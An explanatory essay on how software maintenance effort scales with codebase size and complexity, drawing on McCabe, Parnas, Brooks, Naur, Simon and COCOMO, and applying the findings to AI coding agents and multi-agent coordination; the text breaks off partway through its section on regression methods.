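# Software complexity, project size and the human steering of AI-written code

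## What do size, complexity and maintenance mean, and what is the claim about AI?

Software maintenance means changing a program after its first release to fix faults, adapt it to new machines and rules, or add features that users request. Many engineers believe that maintenance effort grows faster than program size, so a system ten times as large takes more than ten times the effort to maintain. Now that AI systems write a lot of code, many people also conclude that AI tools are enough for a small program, but that a large, long-lived one still needs skilled people to direct the work. This conclusion groups size, difficulty and age together, although they can vary separately.

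### Size

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had roughly 10,000 lines of code when the student Linus Torvalds announced it in August 1991, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux was announced by Linus Torvalds 35 years ago today*. At the start of November 2026 it had 41,605,120 lines, according to a count from the Linux news site Phoronix cited in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). About a quarter of those are comments and blank lines, which leaves 31.4 million lines of code.

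Lines of code (LOC) are the most common measure of the size of a codebase, which is all the source code of one software system, including its tests and configuration. Line counts are less exact than their eight digits suggest. In June 2026, *108 тысяч файлов и почти 44 млн строк* (Antipov, 2026) put Linux 7.2 at nearly 44 million lines. The count two releases later was lower, which deleted code or a different way of counting could explain. About 6.3 million of the lines in the June count belonged to drivers for one family of graphics chips, which a developer repairing the file system has little reason to read.

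Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points in 1979 in an attempt to measure what software does for its users. As IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis* explains, an analyst counts the software's inputs, outputs, queries, files and interfaces, whatever language it is written in. Each item has a weight. With the weights in the University of Miami's *Albrecht's Function point Analysis*, an address book with two simple inputs (add an entry, delete an entry), one printed list, one search and one permanent file scores 2 × 3 + 4 + 3 + 7 = 20 points, before a correction for matters such as reliable backup. The University of Helsinki gives averages of 128 lines per point in C and 31 in Java, so the address book would take about 2,560 lines in C and 620 in Java. The Java average is based on too little data to be precise, but a fourfold gap is a good reason not to compare line counts across languages.

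Lines of code remain a popular measure because a tool can count them in seconds, while function points require a person to judge every item. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* quotes Steve McConnell, a writer on software estimation, as saying that lines of code are a terrible measure but that every alternative is worse.

### Complexity, coupling, debt and age

Short code can be very hard to test. McCabe (1976) objected to limiting program modules to 50 lines or two pages. His counterexample was a 50-line program made of 25 IF statements in a row. Each IF statement can go either way, so the program has up to 2^25 (about 33.5 million) paths through it, and a tester will try only a tiny fraction of them.

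McCabe's measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, from which all the other paths can be put together. For a single routine, drawn as a graph with n blocks of straight-line code and e possible jumps between them, the complexity is e − n + 2. In ordinary structured code this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, so the 25 IFs score 26, and adding a thousand statements without a branch would not change the score. The National Bureau of Standards (1982) pointed out the converse of the counterexample, that a physically large program can have relatively low complexity.

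McCabe suggested a complexity limit of 10 per module, which he thought reasonable but "not magical". He found scores as high as 64 among 24 routines from a real-time graphics system. The project's members told him they had picked those routines because they were troublesome, and their ranking of the routines by reliability closely matched his ranking by complexity. This evidence supports the measure only modestly, because it comes from one project and a hand-picked sample.

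McCabe defines the complexity of a whole program as the sum of the complexities of its routines. This sum does not measure coupling, the degree to which changing one part of a program forces changes in others. Some coupling is visible in the code, as when one routine calls another, but some is not. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, an essay by an engineer who reviews changes to a project of over a million lines, cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that once a program has enough users, somebody depends on every behaviour they can observe, even the order of items in a data file. A developer who changes that order may break someone else's software without editing it. The result is a regression, a fault in which something that used to work stops working after a change.

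Technical debt is the part of the difficulty that programmers create by taking shortcuts that make later changes harder. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on building financial software. Cunningham accepted shipping immature code that works, because a little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. If the team leaves the code in place, every minute programmers spend on the not-quite-right code counts as interest, and enough of it can bring an organisation to a standstill.

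Age is a separate factor from size and complexity. It matters even though code does not wear out, because the people who understand the code leave and the languages and machines around it change. FedScoop quotes US government auditors as saying that a "dwindling number of people" have the skills for Treasury systems written in COBOL and assembly language. Such a program can be risky to change even if it is small and plainly written. Linux, by contrast, is 35 years old and still actively developed. *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) describes nearly ten changes an hour, a new release every eight to nine weeks and record numbers of first-time contributors.

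### What maintenance includes and what it costs

Maintenance covers all changes after first release, which is wider than the everyday sense of repair. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), leaves out the running of software, such as backups and system administration. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* gives the traditional division:

- perfective maintenance, which adds or refines functions (50 percent)
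- adaptive maintenance, which fits the software to new circumstances (25 percent)
- corrective maintenance, which removes errors (21 percent)
- preventive maintenance, which makes future changes easier (4 percent)

The percentages go back to studies from the early 1980s, and the same overview advises readers to treat them with caution. SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in a standard guide to the profession's knowledge, supports their broad message, putting work other than fixing faults at over 80 percent of maintenance.

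The usual figure for maintenance as a share of a system's lifetime cost is 60 to 80 percent, the range in IEEE's *Software maintenance*, an undated overview. Robert Glass gave 40 to 80 percent, with an average of 60, in a 2001 column, *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering*. These ranges have less evidence behind them than their frequent repetition suggests. In *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, Minkiewicz reports a general belief that the share is 65 to 85 percent, but notes that very few recent studies address the question.

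Older studies also measured different things. The table that Software Maintenance Blog (2009) reproduces includes a 1981 figure of over 50 percent of staff time in 487 organisations, a 1993 figure of 75 percent of big companies' information-system budgets, and two figures, from 1990 and 2000, of over 90 percent of total software costs. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, found that federal agencies typically report spending about 80 percent of their IT money on existing systems. This much-quoted figure also measures something different, because it is a share of yearly budgets and includes operations.

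Even a reliable figure of 80 percent would not show that maintenance gets harder with size. Most maintenance adds or adapts functions, so a high share may only mean that people used the program for a long time and kept wanting more from it.

### How a coding agent works on a codebase

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests in a loop, with little step-by-step direction. Suppose a user reports that an export button loses accented letters. The agent searches the codebase for likely words and reads the relevant parts of the files it finds. It then edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message as new text and tries another edit. The loop ends when the tests pass, the model stops without a fix, or it reaches a limit on time or money. The result is often a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews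 before it becomes part of the system.

Everything the model takes into account at one step, including the request, the open files, the error messages and its own earlier notes, has to fit in its context window. If we assume, for illustration, that a line of code is ten tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and the window is a million tokens, the window holds 100,000 lines. Linux in 1991 would fit ten times over, but the Linux code of 2026 is more than 300 times too large, so the agent has to work from the parts its searches find.

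How much this matters depends on coupling. If a change involves three files, an agent that finds them can ignore the other 31 million lines. If the change also affects a file that shares no obvious words with the request, the agent may never open that file. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* makes a related point, that a well-kept project reduces the amount of code a person or model must take in to make a change.

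The loop also needs a way to determine whether an edit worked. An automatic check is a test suite, reference program or proof checker that determines without a human whether output is right. If the checks cover little of the intended behaviour, an agent's edit can pass all of them and still break the software. People make up for this by steering, which here means setting the goals, choosing the structure, judging the results and taking responsibility for them.

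### Effort as a power of size

Estimators commonly relate work to size with a power law:

Effort = a × Size^b

Effort might be measured in person-months and size in thousands of lines. The factor a sets the general level of effort, and a team with good tools has a low a. The scaling exponent b determines how effort grows with size. For a system ten times as large, the formula gives a × (10 × Size)^b, which is 10^b times the original effort, so the ratio doesn't depend on a. The larger system takes 6.3 times the effort if b = 0.8, 10 times if b = 1, and 15.8 times if b = 1.2. An exponent above 1 means a diseconomy of scale, in which each extra unit of software takes more effort as the project gets larger. The industry averages that McConnell uses imply a b of about 1.1.

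Small differences in b add up over a long history. Linux grew about 3,000-fold between 1991 and 2026. Growth on that scale would multiply the average effort per line by about five if b were 1.2, but would leave it unchanged if b were 1.

Engineers often call such growth exponential, and the essay on maintainability uses the same word for the difficulty of reviewing a change. Taken literally, this is a much stronger claim than a power law. If review effort doubled with every additional 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line change would take 512 times as much effort as a 1,000-line change. Under a power law with b = 1.2, it would take 15.8 times as much. The essay has no measurements that could show which is more accurate.

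A diseconomy of scale would not, by itself, limit AI to small projects. In the formula, a tool that halves the work at every size halves a and leaves b unchanged. Large systems would still take disproportionately more work, but the tool would be just as useful on them. For AI to work well on small projects but poorly on large ones, its benefit has to shrink as size increases.

### The claim in three links

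The argument for the common view therefore has three links:

1. The effort and risk of maintaining software grow faster than its size.
2. Coding agents get worse as software gets larger or older.
3. Skilled people supply what the agents lack.

Any of these three links can fail. The first fails if b is 1 or less, or if good structure keeps most changes local however large the codebase becomes. The second fails if agents can reliably find the few files that matter in a codebase of any size. The third fails if people also lose track of how large systems work, or if better automatic checks can do the judging instead. If the first link failed because effort grew only in proportion to size, the conclusion could still hold, since limited context alone might make agents do badly in large codebases.

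AI already contributes to large systems, and the claim allows for this. Maintainers accepted 19,671 changes in the opening phase of work on Linux 7.4, compared with the usual 13,000 to 14,000 or fewer. Phoronix, as quoted by Slashdot, attributes the recent rise to AI. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports Torvalds's more cautious view that AI might not be the only cause, and mentions that people expect 7.4 to be a release with long-term support. Phoronix also describes the maintainers as overwhelmed by AI-generated bug reports and fixes. It is still unclear how much of the maintainers' role agents could take over.

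### Four kinds of "large"

People who argue about AI and "large" software often mix up four quantities. The essay on maintainability has an example of each from ordinary work on long-lived software.

| What is large | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Lines or function points in the whole codebase | A project of over a million lines |
| One change | Lines added, altered or deleted together | A pull request of over 10,000 lines |
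| The task | Time from request to finished result | A week spent directing an agent |
| The series of changes | Successive changes to the same code | A return to the same area six months later |

The length of a task, the size of the change and the size of the system can vary independently. A fault in Linux may take a week to find and one line to repair, which is a long task and a tiny change in a huge system. An agent that writes a 10,000-line program from scratch makes a large change with no existing system to start from.

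They also cause different problems. A large system makes the relevant code harder to find, and a large change is harder to review. A long task fills the context window with the agent's own history. A long series of changes lets technical debt build up, and whoever makes the next change is less likely to know the reasons for the earlier ones. The essay's worry about the return after six months belongs to this last kind, because an agent that rewrites the code from scratch discards what a week of careful guidance and months of real use had settled. An experiment in which an agent repairs one fault in a huge codebase, then receives a fresh copy for the next fault, cannot detect that problem because the agent never builds on its own earlier work.

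## Why might a program twice the size need more than twice the work?

The parts of a program can affect one another, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Writers on software have also blamed the limits of a programmer's memory and the time colleagues spend keeping one another informed. The cause matters for AI because a difficulty in the code itself affects anyone who changes it, person or machine, whereas one that comes from human memory or from running a large team might shrink or vanish when an agent does the work.

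### Interactions in the code

A program with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of parts. Ten parts have 45 pairs, 20 parts have 190 and 100 parts have 4,950. If a programmer had to consider every pair, going from ten parts to 20 would more than quadruple the work.

Real programs stay well below the maximum the formula gives, because most parts don't interact with one another. If each part interacted with five others no matter how large the program became, doubling the program would only double the interactions. The actual growth depends on how many of the possible interactions a program contains.

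Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's mainframe operating system OS/360, thought software unusual in how little it repeats itself. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he argued that a larger program has more different parts, because programmers merge similar pieces of code into one routine, whereas a builder can double a housing estate by putting up the same houses again. In most cases, Brooks wrote, these parts interact so that complexity grows "much more than linearly" with size. He based this on experience and gave no measurements.

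Interactions also make changes more work to test. A fault that shows up in one place often has effects elsewhere, and Brooks (1975) estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* that a repair has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new fault. He wrote that, in theory, a programmer should rerun all the earlier tests after each repair. If a program twice the size has twice as many tests and needs twice as many repairs, it needs four times as many test runs.

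All of this extra work comes from the code itself, so it should apply to an AI agent as well. Running the tests now takes mostly computer time for both people and agents, but whoever makes a change still has to work out which untested behaviour it might affect.

### What modular design changes

Suppose a designer sorts 100 parts into ten groups of ten and lets the groups affect one another only as wholes. Each group contains 45 pairs of parts, which makes 450 pairs, and the ten groups form another 45. The total is 495, a tenth of the 4,950 pairs among 100 ungrouped parts.

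The saving increases with size. With 1,000 parts and one more level of grouping, the total is 4,995 pairs instead of 499,500. A hierarchy of tens with n parts has 5(n − 1) pairs, which is almost exactly proportional to n. If work were proportional to the number of pairs, good structure would lower the scaling exponent b from about 2 to about 1.

The social scientist Herbert Simon made the general case with a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and both have to stop whenever the phone rings. When Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but if the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each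 part added, he finishes nine in ten of the assemblies he starts, while Tempus finishes 44 of every million watches he starts.

Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when most attempts use all ten. On the same assumptions, doubling the watch to 2,000 parts would double Hora's time and multiply Tempus's by about 23,000. Unlike an unfinished watch, saved code stays intact when work is interrupted, but a programmer can lose their grasp of half-finished work, and recovering it takes much more effort when the design has no parts that can be finished and left alone.

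Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but the whole building takes days. Each room is therefore almost independent of the others in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by their overall temperatures. In a program with this structure, a programmer could work on one module while knowing little about how the others work inside.

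Nature has many such systems because, Simon argued, forms with stable sub-assemblies are the ones that have time to evolve. No similar process keeps the parts of a program separate while someone is writing it. Walls separate the rooms of a building, but any line of a program may be able to refer to a distant one by name. Programmers have to separate the parts themselves and then keep them separate. Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady concluded from successive releases of a large operating system that repairs tend to erode a system's structure.

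Cutting a program into pieces is not enough. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas observed that the systems most often cited as problems were already highly modular. He thought programmers had drawn the boundaries between modules in the wrong places. His example was a program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

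The usual design had one module for each step in the flowchart, and the modules worked directly on shared tables of data. In Parnas's alternative, a separate module stored the lines, and the others could access a character only by calling that module's functions. Each module hid one design decision from the rest, a principle known as information hiding. Parnas then considered five decisions that might later change.

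| Decision that changes | Modules to revise in the flowchart design | Modules to revise with information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one memory word | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the rotations instead of storing them | Rotation, alphabetising, output | Rotation |
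| Alphabetising everything in advance | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Parnas believed that a flowchart was adequate for programs of about 5,000 to 10,000 instructions but not for much larger ones. For those, he recommended listing the decisions that were difficult or likely to change and giving each its own module. This takes foresight, and Parnas later decided that his own design had wrongly fixed the order of the rotations, ruling out other workable versions. His example is also slight evidence, because a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two. It illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much effort it saves in a large system.

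Brooks's more basic objection was that Parnas's plan to shield programmers from the details of other people's modules works only if the interfaces between modules are complete and precise. He agreed that such interfaces were sound design, but called relying on their perfection "a recipe for disaster". A programmer who sees only one side of an interface is unlikely to notice what it leaves out. A common omission is behaviour that other code relies on but the interface doesn't specify, as in Hyrum's Law.

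Modular code should help an agent at least as much as a person, but agents do not always write it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared agents that rebuilt existing programs from scratch, alone or with helper agents in parallel. On one task, a viewer for differences between files, the lone agent put nearly all its code in a single file. The agent with helpers wrote more modular code and scored clearly higher at equal cost. Where the lone agent divided its code into modules, the gap was small or the lone agent scored higher. The comparison covers three tasks and did not vary modularity by itself, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the result.

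### Difficulty that comes from the problem

Some interactions come from the problem itself, so no design can remove them. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks called this difficulty essential and the rest accidental. The essential part is working out a precise set of interlocking concepts: what data the program handles, how the items relate and what should happen to them. The accidental part is expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a particular machine. Much essential complexity is arbitrary, because the software must conform to human institutions and to other systems. For example, a payroll program has to follow the tax code as it stands.

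Whether work grows faster than size depends on the problem. Unrelated reports can be written separately, so twice as many should take about twice the work. But a new tax rule may interact with many of the earlier rules, so each added rule can take more work than the one before.

Brooks concluded that if accidental work takes half of a programmer's time, a tool that eliminates it can at most double productivity. A tenfold gain would require accidental work to take nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks doubted that it did. He was equally doubtful about artificial intelligence, which in 1986 meant such things as expert systems and speech recognition.

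The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to tools that leave the essential work to people. A coding agent that also proposes the design and tests the result is doing some of the essential work, so Brooks's ceiling doesn't limit it. The agent still has to handle the essential complexity, because it must get the same tax rules right as a human programmer.

### What one mind can hold

Brooks suspected that effort rises as a power of program size even for someone working alone, when the only communication is "that of a man with his memories". He cited figures in which a program of about 3,200 words of machine memory took a single programmer 178 hours on average, while a program half that size took less than a quarter as long. The problems were not strictly comparable, but he took the figures as a hint of this pattern.

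In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory, and that code and documents are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world and why that part is the way it is. Above all, they can tell how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

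One of Naur's two cases concerned a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B set out to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the full program text, extensive design notes and access to group A for advice. But several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the notes discussed at length, and would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity with patches. Members of group A spotted these problems at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

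The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and the producer's guidance, but still regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

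Naur argued that people can recognise the relevant similarities without being able to state them as rules, much as they recognise faces. Several ways of making a change will usually work, but only someone with the theory can tell which of them fits the design. He therefore described a program as dead once the team that understood it had broken up, even if the program kept running. He called reviving a dead program from its documents alone "strictly impossible", although he went on to treat revival as merely costly and unwise. He thought a new team would usually do better to start afresh.

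Naur knew of his two cases at first hand or from people involved, but two cases can't show how common the problem is. They are also weak evidence about how the work grows with size, and he limited his conclusion to certain kinds of large program. Size could still matter, because once a program is too large for one person to understand, several people have to share the theory and keep their versions of it consistent.

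Naur's argument can be extended to AI agents only by inference. Human teams lose the theory of a program as people forget and change jobs, and an agent can read code much faster than a new recruit. But an agent that starts each session with an empty conversation has only the code and any notes from earlier sessions. It is like group B without group A to consult, so it may have to rebuild the theory every time and may add patches where it fails to. Naur would have denied that a machine could hold a theory at all, since he thought theories inseparable from human beings. His main reason was that rules cannot express them. Language models don't work from a written list of rules, so his reason doesn't settle whether they can hold a theory.

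The closest experimental evidence goes against the worry about forgetting. On three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues compared an agent that kept resuming one long conversation with a chain of sessions that each started with the existing code but no conversation history. The fresh sessions made faster early progress on every task with both generations of the model, and on one task the newer model also reached a clearly better final result with fresh sessions. The resumed agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

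These agents built new programs within hours, and they could run the original program at any time to check the correct behaviour. An agent that maintains a ten-year-old system often has no such reference, and it also needs to know why earlier programmers rejected the obvious alternatives. The experiment does not test how agents cope when those reasons have been forgotten.

### Coordination between people

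Large programs usually need large teams, and a team adds work of its own. *The Mythical Man-Month* divides this added work into training, which grows in proportion to the number of workers, and communication, which can grow with the number of pairs of workers. If every worker must coordinate with every other, three workers need three times as much communication as two, and four need six times as much as two.

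Brooks described a 12-month job for one person that a manager assigns to three people for four months. The first month's work takes two months, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it in. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. By the end of the third month, more than seven person-months of work remain for five people to do in one month, so the project is as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks's Law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though Brooks said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

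Organisations reduce the number of pairs of people who need to communicate as modules do for code, by dividing people into teams with defined responsibilities. Some information still has to reach everyone. On OS/360, each programmer had a copy of the complete project workbook. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and about 150 changed pages arrived each day for filing, until the project switched to microfiche.

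This extra work comes from organisations, so an agent that does the work of ten people could avoid most of it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that firms using AI will move towards small, autonomous teams, and supposes that five engineers with agents can match 50 without them. A team of five has ten pairs of colleagues, compared with 1,225 in a team of 50. In the paper's model, each added person creates a fixed amount of coordination work, plus an amount proportional to the output of the agents each person directs. More capable agents therefore increase the work of adding a colleague, because everyone has more of everyone else's code to integrate. The argument is theoretical, and the prediction depends on the formula assumed for coordination work.

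### Coordination between agents

Many agents working at once could bring back the extra work of coordinating a team, but may not if their tasks are separate. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) gives the example of one agent watering a garden while another goes shopping. It also found that when tasks interacted, three agents planning robot movements avoided collisions in every run if they received corrections for one another's plans, but rarely avoided them without those corrections. On a larger task, six agents searched about twice as fast as one.

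For code, the most direct test is *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which gave two agents separate requests that affected the same codebase. In the conflicting tasks, both requests required changes to the same code. For instance, one user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants the option of descending order, so both agents rewrite the same line. In the interface tasks, the agents wrote separate pieces that had to fit together. The table shows how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, and how much computing the conflicting tasks took relative to a single agent.

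| Arrangement | Conflicting tasks | Interface tasks | Relative cost, conflicting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with checkpoints for agreeing changes | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |

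The agents' individual ability explains little of the drop. In 58 percent of the parallel agents' failures on conflicting tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two satisfied both requests. On the interface tasks, many merges produced no conflicts, but the combined code failed because the two halves used different names or forms of data. When the researchers gave each agent the other's request word for word and told them to solve both together, success rose to 56 and 83 percent, close to the single agent's results. On the conflicting tasks, this cost 2.74 times as much.

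Agents that took turns had a problem similar to that of Naur's group B. When the second agent could see the history of earlier edits, the share of hand-offs in which it overwrote the first agent's work rose from 15 to 30 percent. It often compared the earlier edits with its own request, took them for mistaken attempts and replaced them. It had a fuller record of what had changed but did not understand what the changes were for.

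Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that collide, so their results show how badly agents handle collisions, not how often collisions occur. They tested only two agents, so the results also cannot show how the extra work grows as more agents join. *CodeCRDT* (2025) gives some evidence. In 600 trials with agents writing code in a shared document, 5 to 10 percent had conflicts of meaning even though the text merged correctly. The overhead of watching for changes grew with the number of agents multiplied by the number of updates. If each agent makes updates at a steady rate, this overhead grows with the square of the number of agents, as in Brooks's formula for people.

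A common goal and a main agent in charge make coordination easier, but the helpers may still add little. On randomly drawn tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that parallel helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a lone agent. The gain was larger on some hard tasks, though much of it came from extra checking. In rebuilding a database tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the tests alone and 77 percent with helpers. With a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program's behaviour first, the lone agent reached 75 percent at a fraction of the cost. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent alone, and helpers added two points.

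## Has effort been measured to grow faster than size?

Since the late 1970s, researchers have fitted the power law Effort = a × Size^b to records of finished projects, partly to find out whether effort grows faster than size (b > 1). They have not settled the question. *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development* (Comstock, Jiang and Davies, 2011) reported no consensus on whether productivity rises or falls as projects get larger. The best-known cost models put b slightly above 1, while many direct fits put it below 1. Most of the evidence concerns the effort of building a system, so it applies only indirectly to the effort of maintaining one.

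### The COCOMO models

The software engineer Barry Boehm published COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, in 1981 to predict how many person-months a project will take. His projects fell into three classes, and the exponent on project size was 1.05 for the most familiar and flexible projects, 1.12 for an intermediate class, and 1.20 for projects that broke new ground under tight constraints. Doubling the size therefore multiplies effort by 2.07 in the first class and by 2.30 in the last.

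Boehm, Clark and colleagues gave two main reasons for exponents above 1 in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (1995). Larger projects have more people who need to communicate, and each piece of a large system needs extra work to design, test and maintain its interfaces with the rest. They also described an opposite effect. Some costs, such as adapting tools and setting standards, are about the same for any project, so a small project benefits from growing because it spreads them over more code.

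COCOMO II, the successor model, has no fixed classes. An estimator rates the project on five scale factors: how familiar this kind of project is, how flexible the requirements are, how much of the architecture and risk the team resolves early, how well the people involved cooperate, and how mature the organisation's working methods are. Poor ratings have higher values. The formula in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) is

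b = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of the five scale factors)

The manual uses b = 1.15 for an average large project. With 100,000 lines of code, such a project takes 2.94 × 100^1.15 = 587 person-months, or about 20 people working for 30 months.

The 1995 draft of this formula started from 1.01 instead of 0.91, so b was always above 1. In the 2000 version, b falls below 1 if the factors add up to less than 9. In the draft, b rises from 1.01 with the best possible ratings to 1.26 with the worst, which means about three times as much effort at 100,000 lines. According to the formula, a team can avoid much of the diseconomy by settling the architecture early and working well together.

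The developers calibrated COCOMO II on 161 projects. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) reports that the model's estimates for those projects were within 30 percent of the actual effort three-quarters of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful in planning, but it is weak evidence about the exponent b. Over a tenfold increase in size, the difference between b = 1 and b = 1.1 is only 26 percent, which is less than the model's error on many single projects. The model's form also reflects its developers' judgement, because they put a factor in the exponent if they thought it had more influence on larger projects.

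McConnell's figures agree with COCOMO. He puts a 10,000-line system at 13.5 staff-months and a 100,000-line system at 170, where proportional growth would give 135. That is 12.6 times the effort for 10 times the code, which implies an exponent b of 1.10. Coding Horror also reproduces a table of productivity by project size.

| Project size (lines) | Lines per staff-year, range | COCOMO average |
|---|---|---|
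| 10,000 | 2,000–25,000 | 3,200 |
| 100,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 700–10,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 300–5,000 | 1,600 |

The average number of lines written per staff-year halves as size grows a thousandfold, which again gives b = 1.10. This does not independently confirm the exponent, because the averages come from COCOMO itself. The ranges are more informative. Among projects of the same size, the most productive write at least 12 times as many lines per staff-year as the least productive, so size alone is a poor predictor of the effort each line will take.

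### The price of understanding existing code

COCOMO II also has a formula for maintenance. It takes the number of lines that programmers add or modify and increases it to cover the effort of understanding the surrounding code. The base increase is 10 percent for code with a clear structure and up-to-date documentation, and 50 percent for tangled code with missing or obsolete documentation. The estimator multiplies this percentage by the programmer's unfamiliarity with the code, rated from 0 to 1.

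Suppose a change involves 2,000 lines. A programmer who works on the code every day does no extra work. A newcomer does the equivalent of 2,200 lines of work if the code is in very good condition and 3,000 if it is in very bad condition. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the code would count as a newcomer every time, but the developers based these figures on people, and the extra work for an agent could be quite different.

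The manual cites two findings in support of the surcharge. One is a 1983 figure that 47 percent of maintenance effort goes into understanding the software. The other is a formula for the interfaces a programmer has to check after changing k of a system's m modules:

k(m − k) + k(k − 1)/2

If every module in a system has an interface with every other, changing two modules out of ten means checking 17 of the 45 interfaces. In a system of 100 modules, changing two means checking 197. The same small change therefore needs nearly 12 times as much checking in a system ten times as large, though few real systems have close to that many interfaces.

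The first COCOMO estimated maintenance by applying its exponents to the size of the whole product. For a product of 10 million lines, the estimates were too high because the changes left most of the code untouched. COCOMO II applies the exponent to the modified code instead. In this model, a large system takes more effort to maintain only if it receives more changes or its code is harder to understand. If the same percentage of the code changes every year regardless of size, maintenance effort still grows faster than size whenever the exponent b is above 1. If the amount of change instead depends on what users ask for, a system could double in size with no increase in yearly maintenance.

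### The same data can give opposite answers

Direct fits to project records often contradict the cost models. *On the Problem of the Software Cost Function* (Dolado, 2001) surveyed twelve studies with exponents from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight were below 1, which means that effort grew more slowly than size. At an exponent of 0.8, a system 100 times as large would take only about 40 times the effort, which few software professionals would believe. Dolado's own analysis of several data sets did not find an exponent significantly different from 1, but size alone did not predict effort satisfactorily across all of them.

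Jørgensen and Kitchenham argue in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models* that the low exponents may come from the statistical method. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of effort against the logarithm of size, which turns a power law into a straight line with slope b. They then fit the line by regression, which finds the slope b1 that predicts effort from size with the smallest squared errors. They could equally well predict size from effort and get a slope b2. If the relationship were exact, b2 would be 1/b1, and both fits would describe the same line.

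Real projects scatter around any line. The correlation r, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relationship, measures how closely they follow it. With s_E and s_S for the spread (standard deviation) of log effort and log size, the two slopes are

b1 = r × s_E / s_S

b2 = r × s_S / s_E

Multiplying the two slopes cancels the spreads and gives b1 × b2 = r². Any scatter makes this product less than 1, so the two fits give different lines.

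Suppose effort and size have the same spread and their correlation r is 0.8, which is typical of software data. Regressing effort on size then gives a slope of b1 = 0.8, which means an economy of scale. Regressing size on effort for the same projects gives b2 = 0.8, which means that size grows more slowly than effort. Inverting b2 gives an exponent of 1/0.8 = 1.25, a strong diseconomy of scale.

Jørgensen and Kitchenham tested both regressions on 3,000 simulated projects in which effort was exactly proportional to size, so the true exponent was 1. After they added random errors of about 10 percent to both size and effort, the usual regression gave an exponent of 0.80 and the reversed one gave 1.25.

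They also ran both regressions on ten data sets. In one, the usual regression showed a statistically significant economy of scale and the reversed one a significant diseconomy. The two regressions gave consistent results for only two data sets, which probably had too few projects to show any departure from b = 1. In the other seven, only one of the two regressions gave a significant result. The usual regression never showed a significant diseconomy, and the reversed one never showed a significant economy. If researchers had customarily predicted size from effort, the literature would probably report many diseconomies of scale.

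Jørgensen and Kitchenham name three causes:

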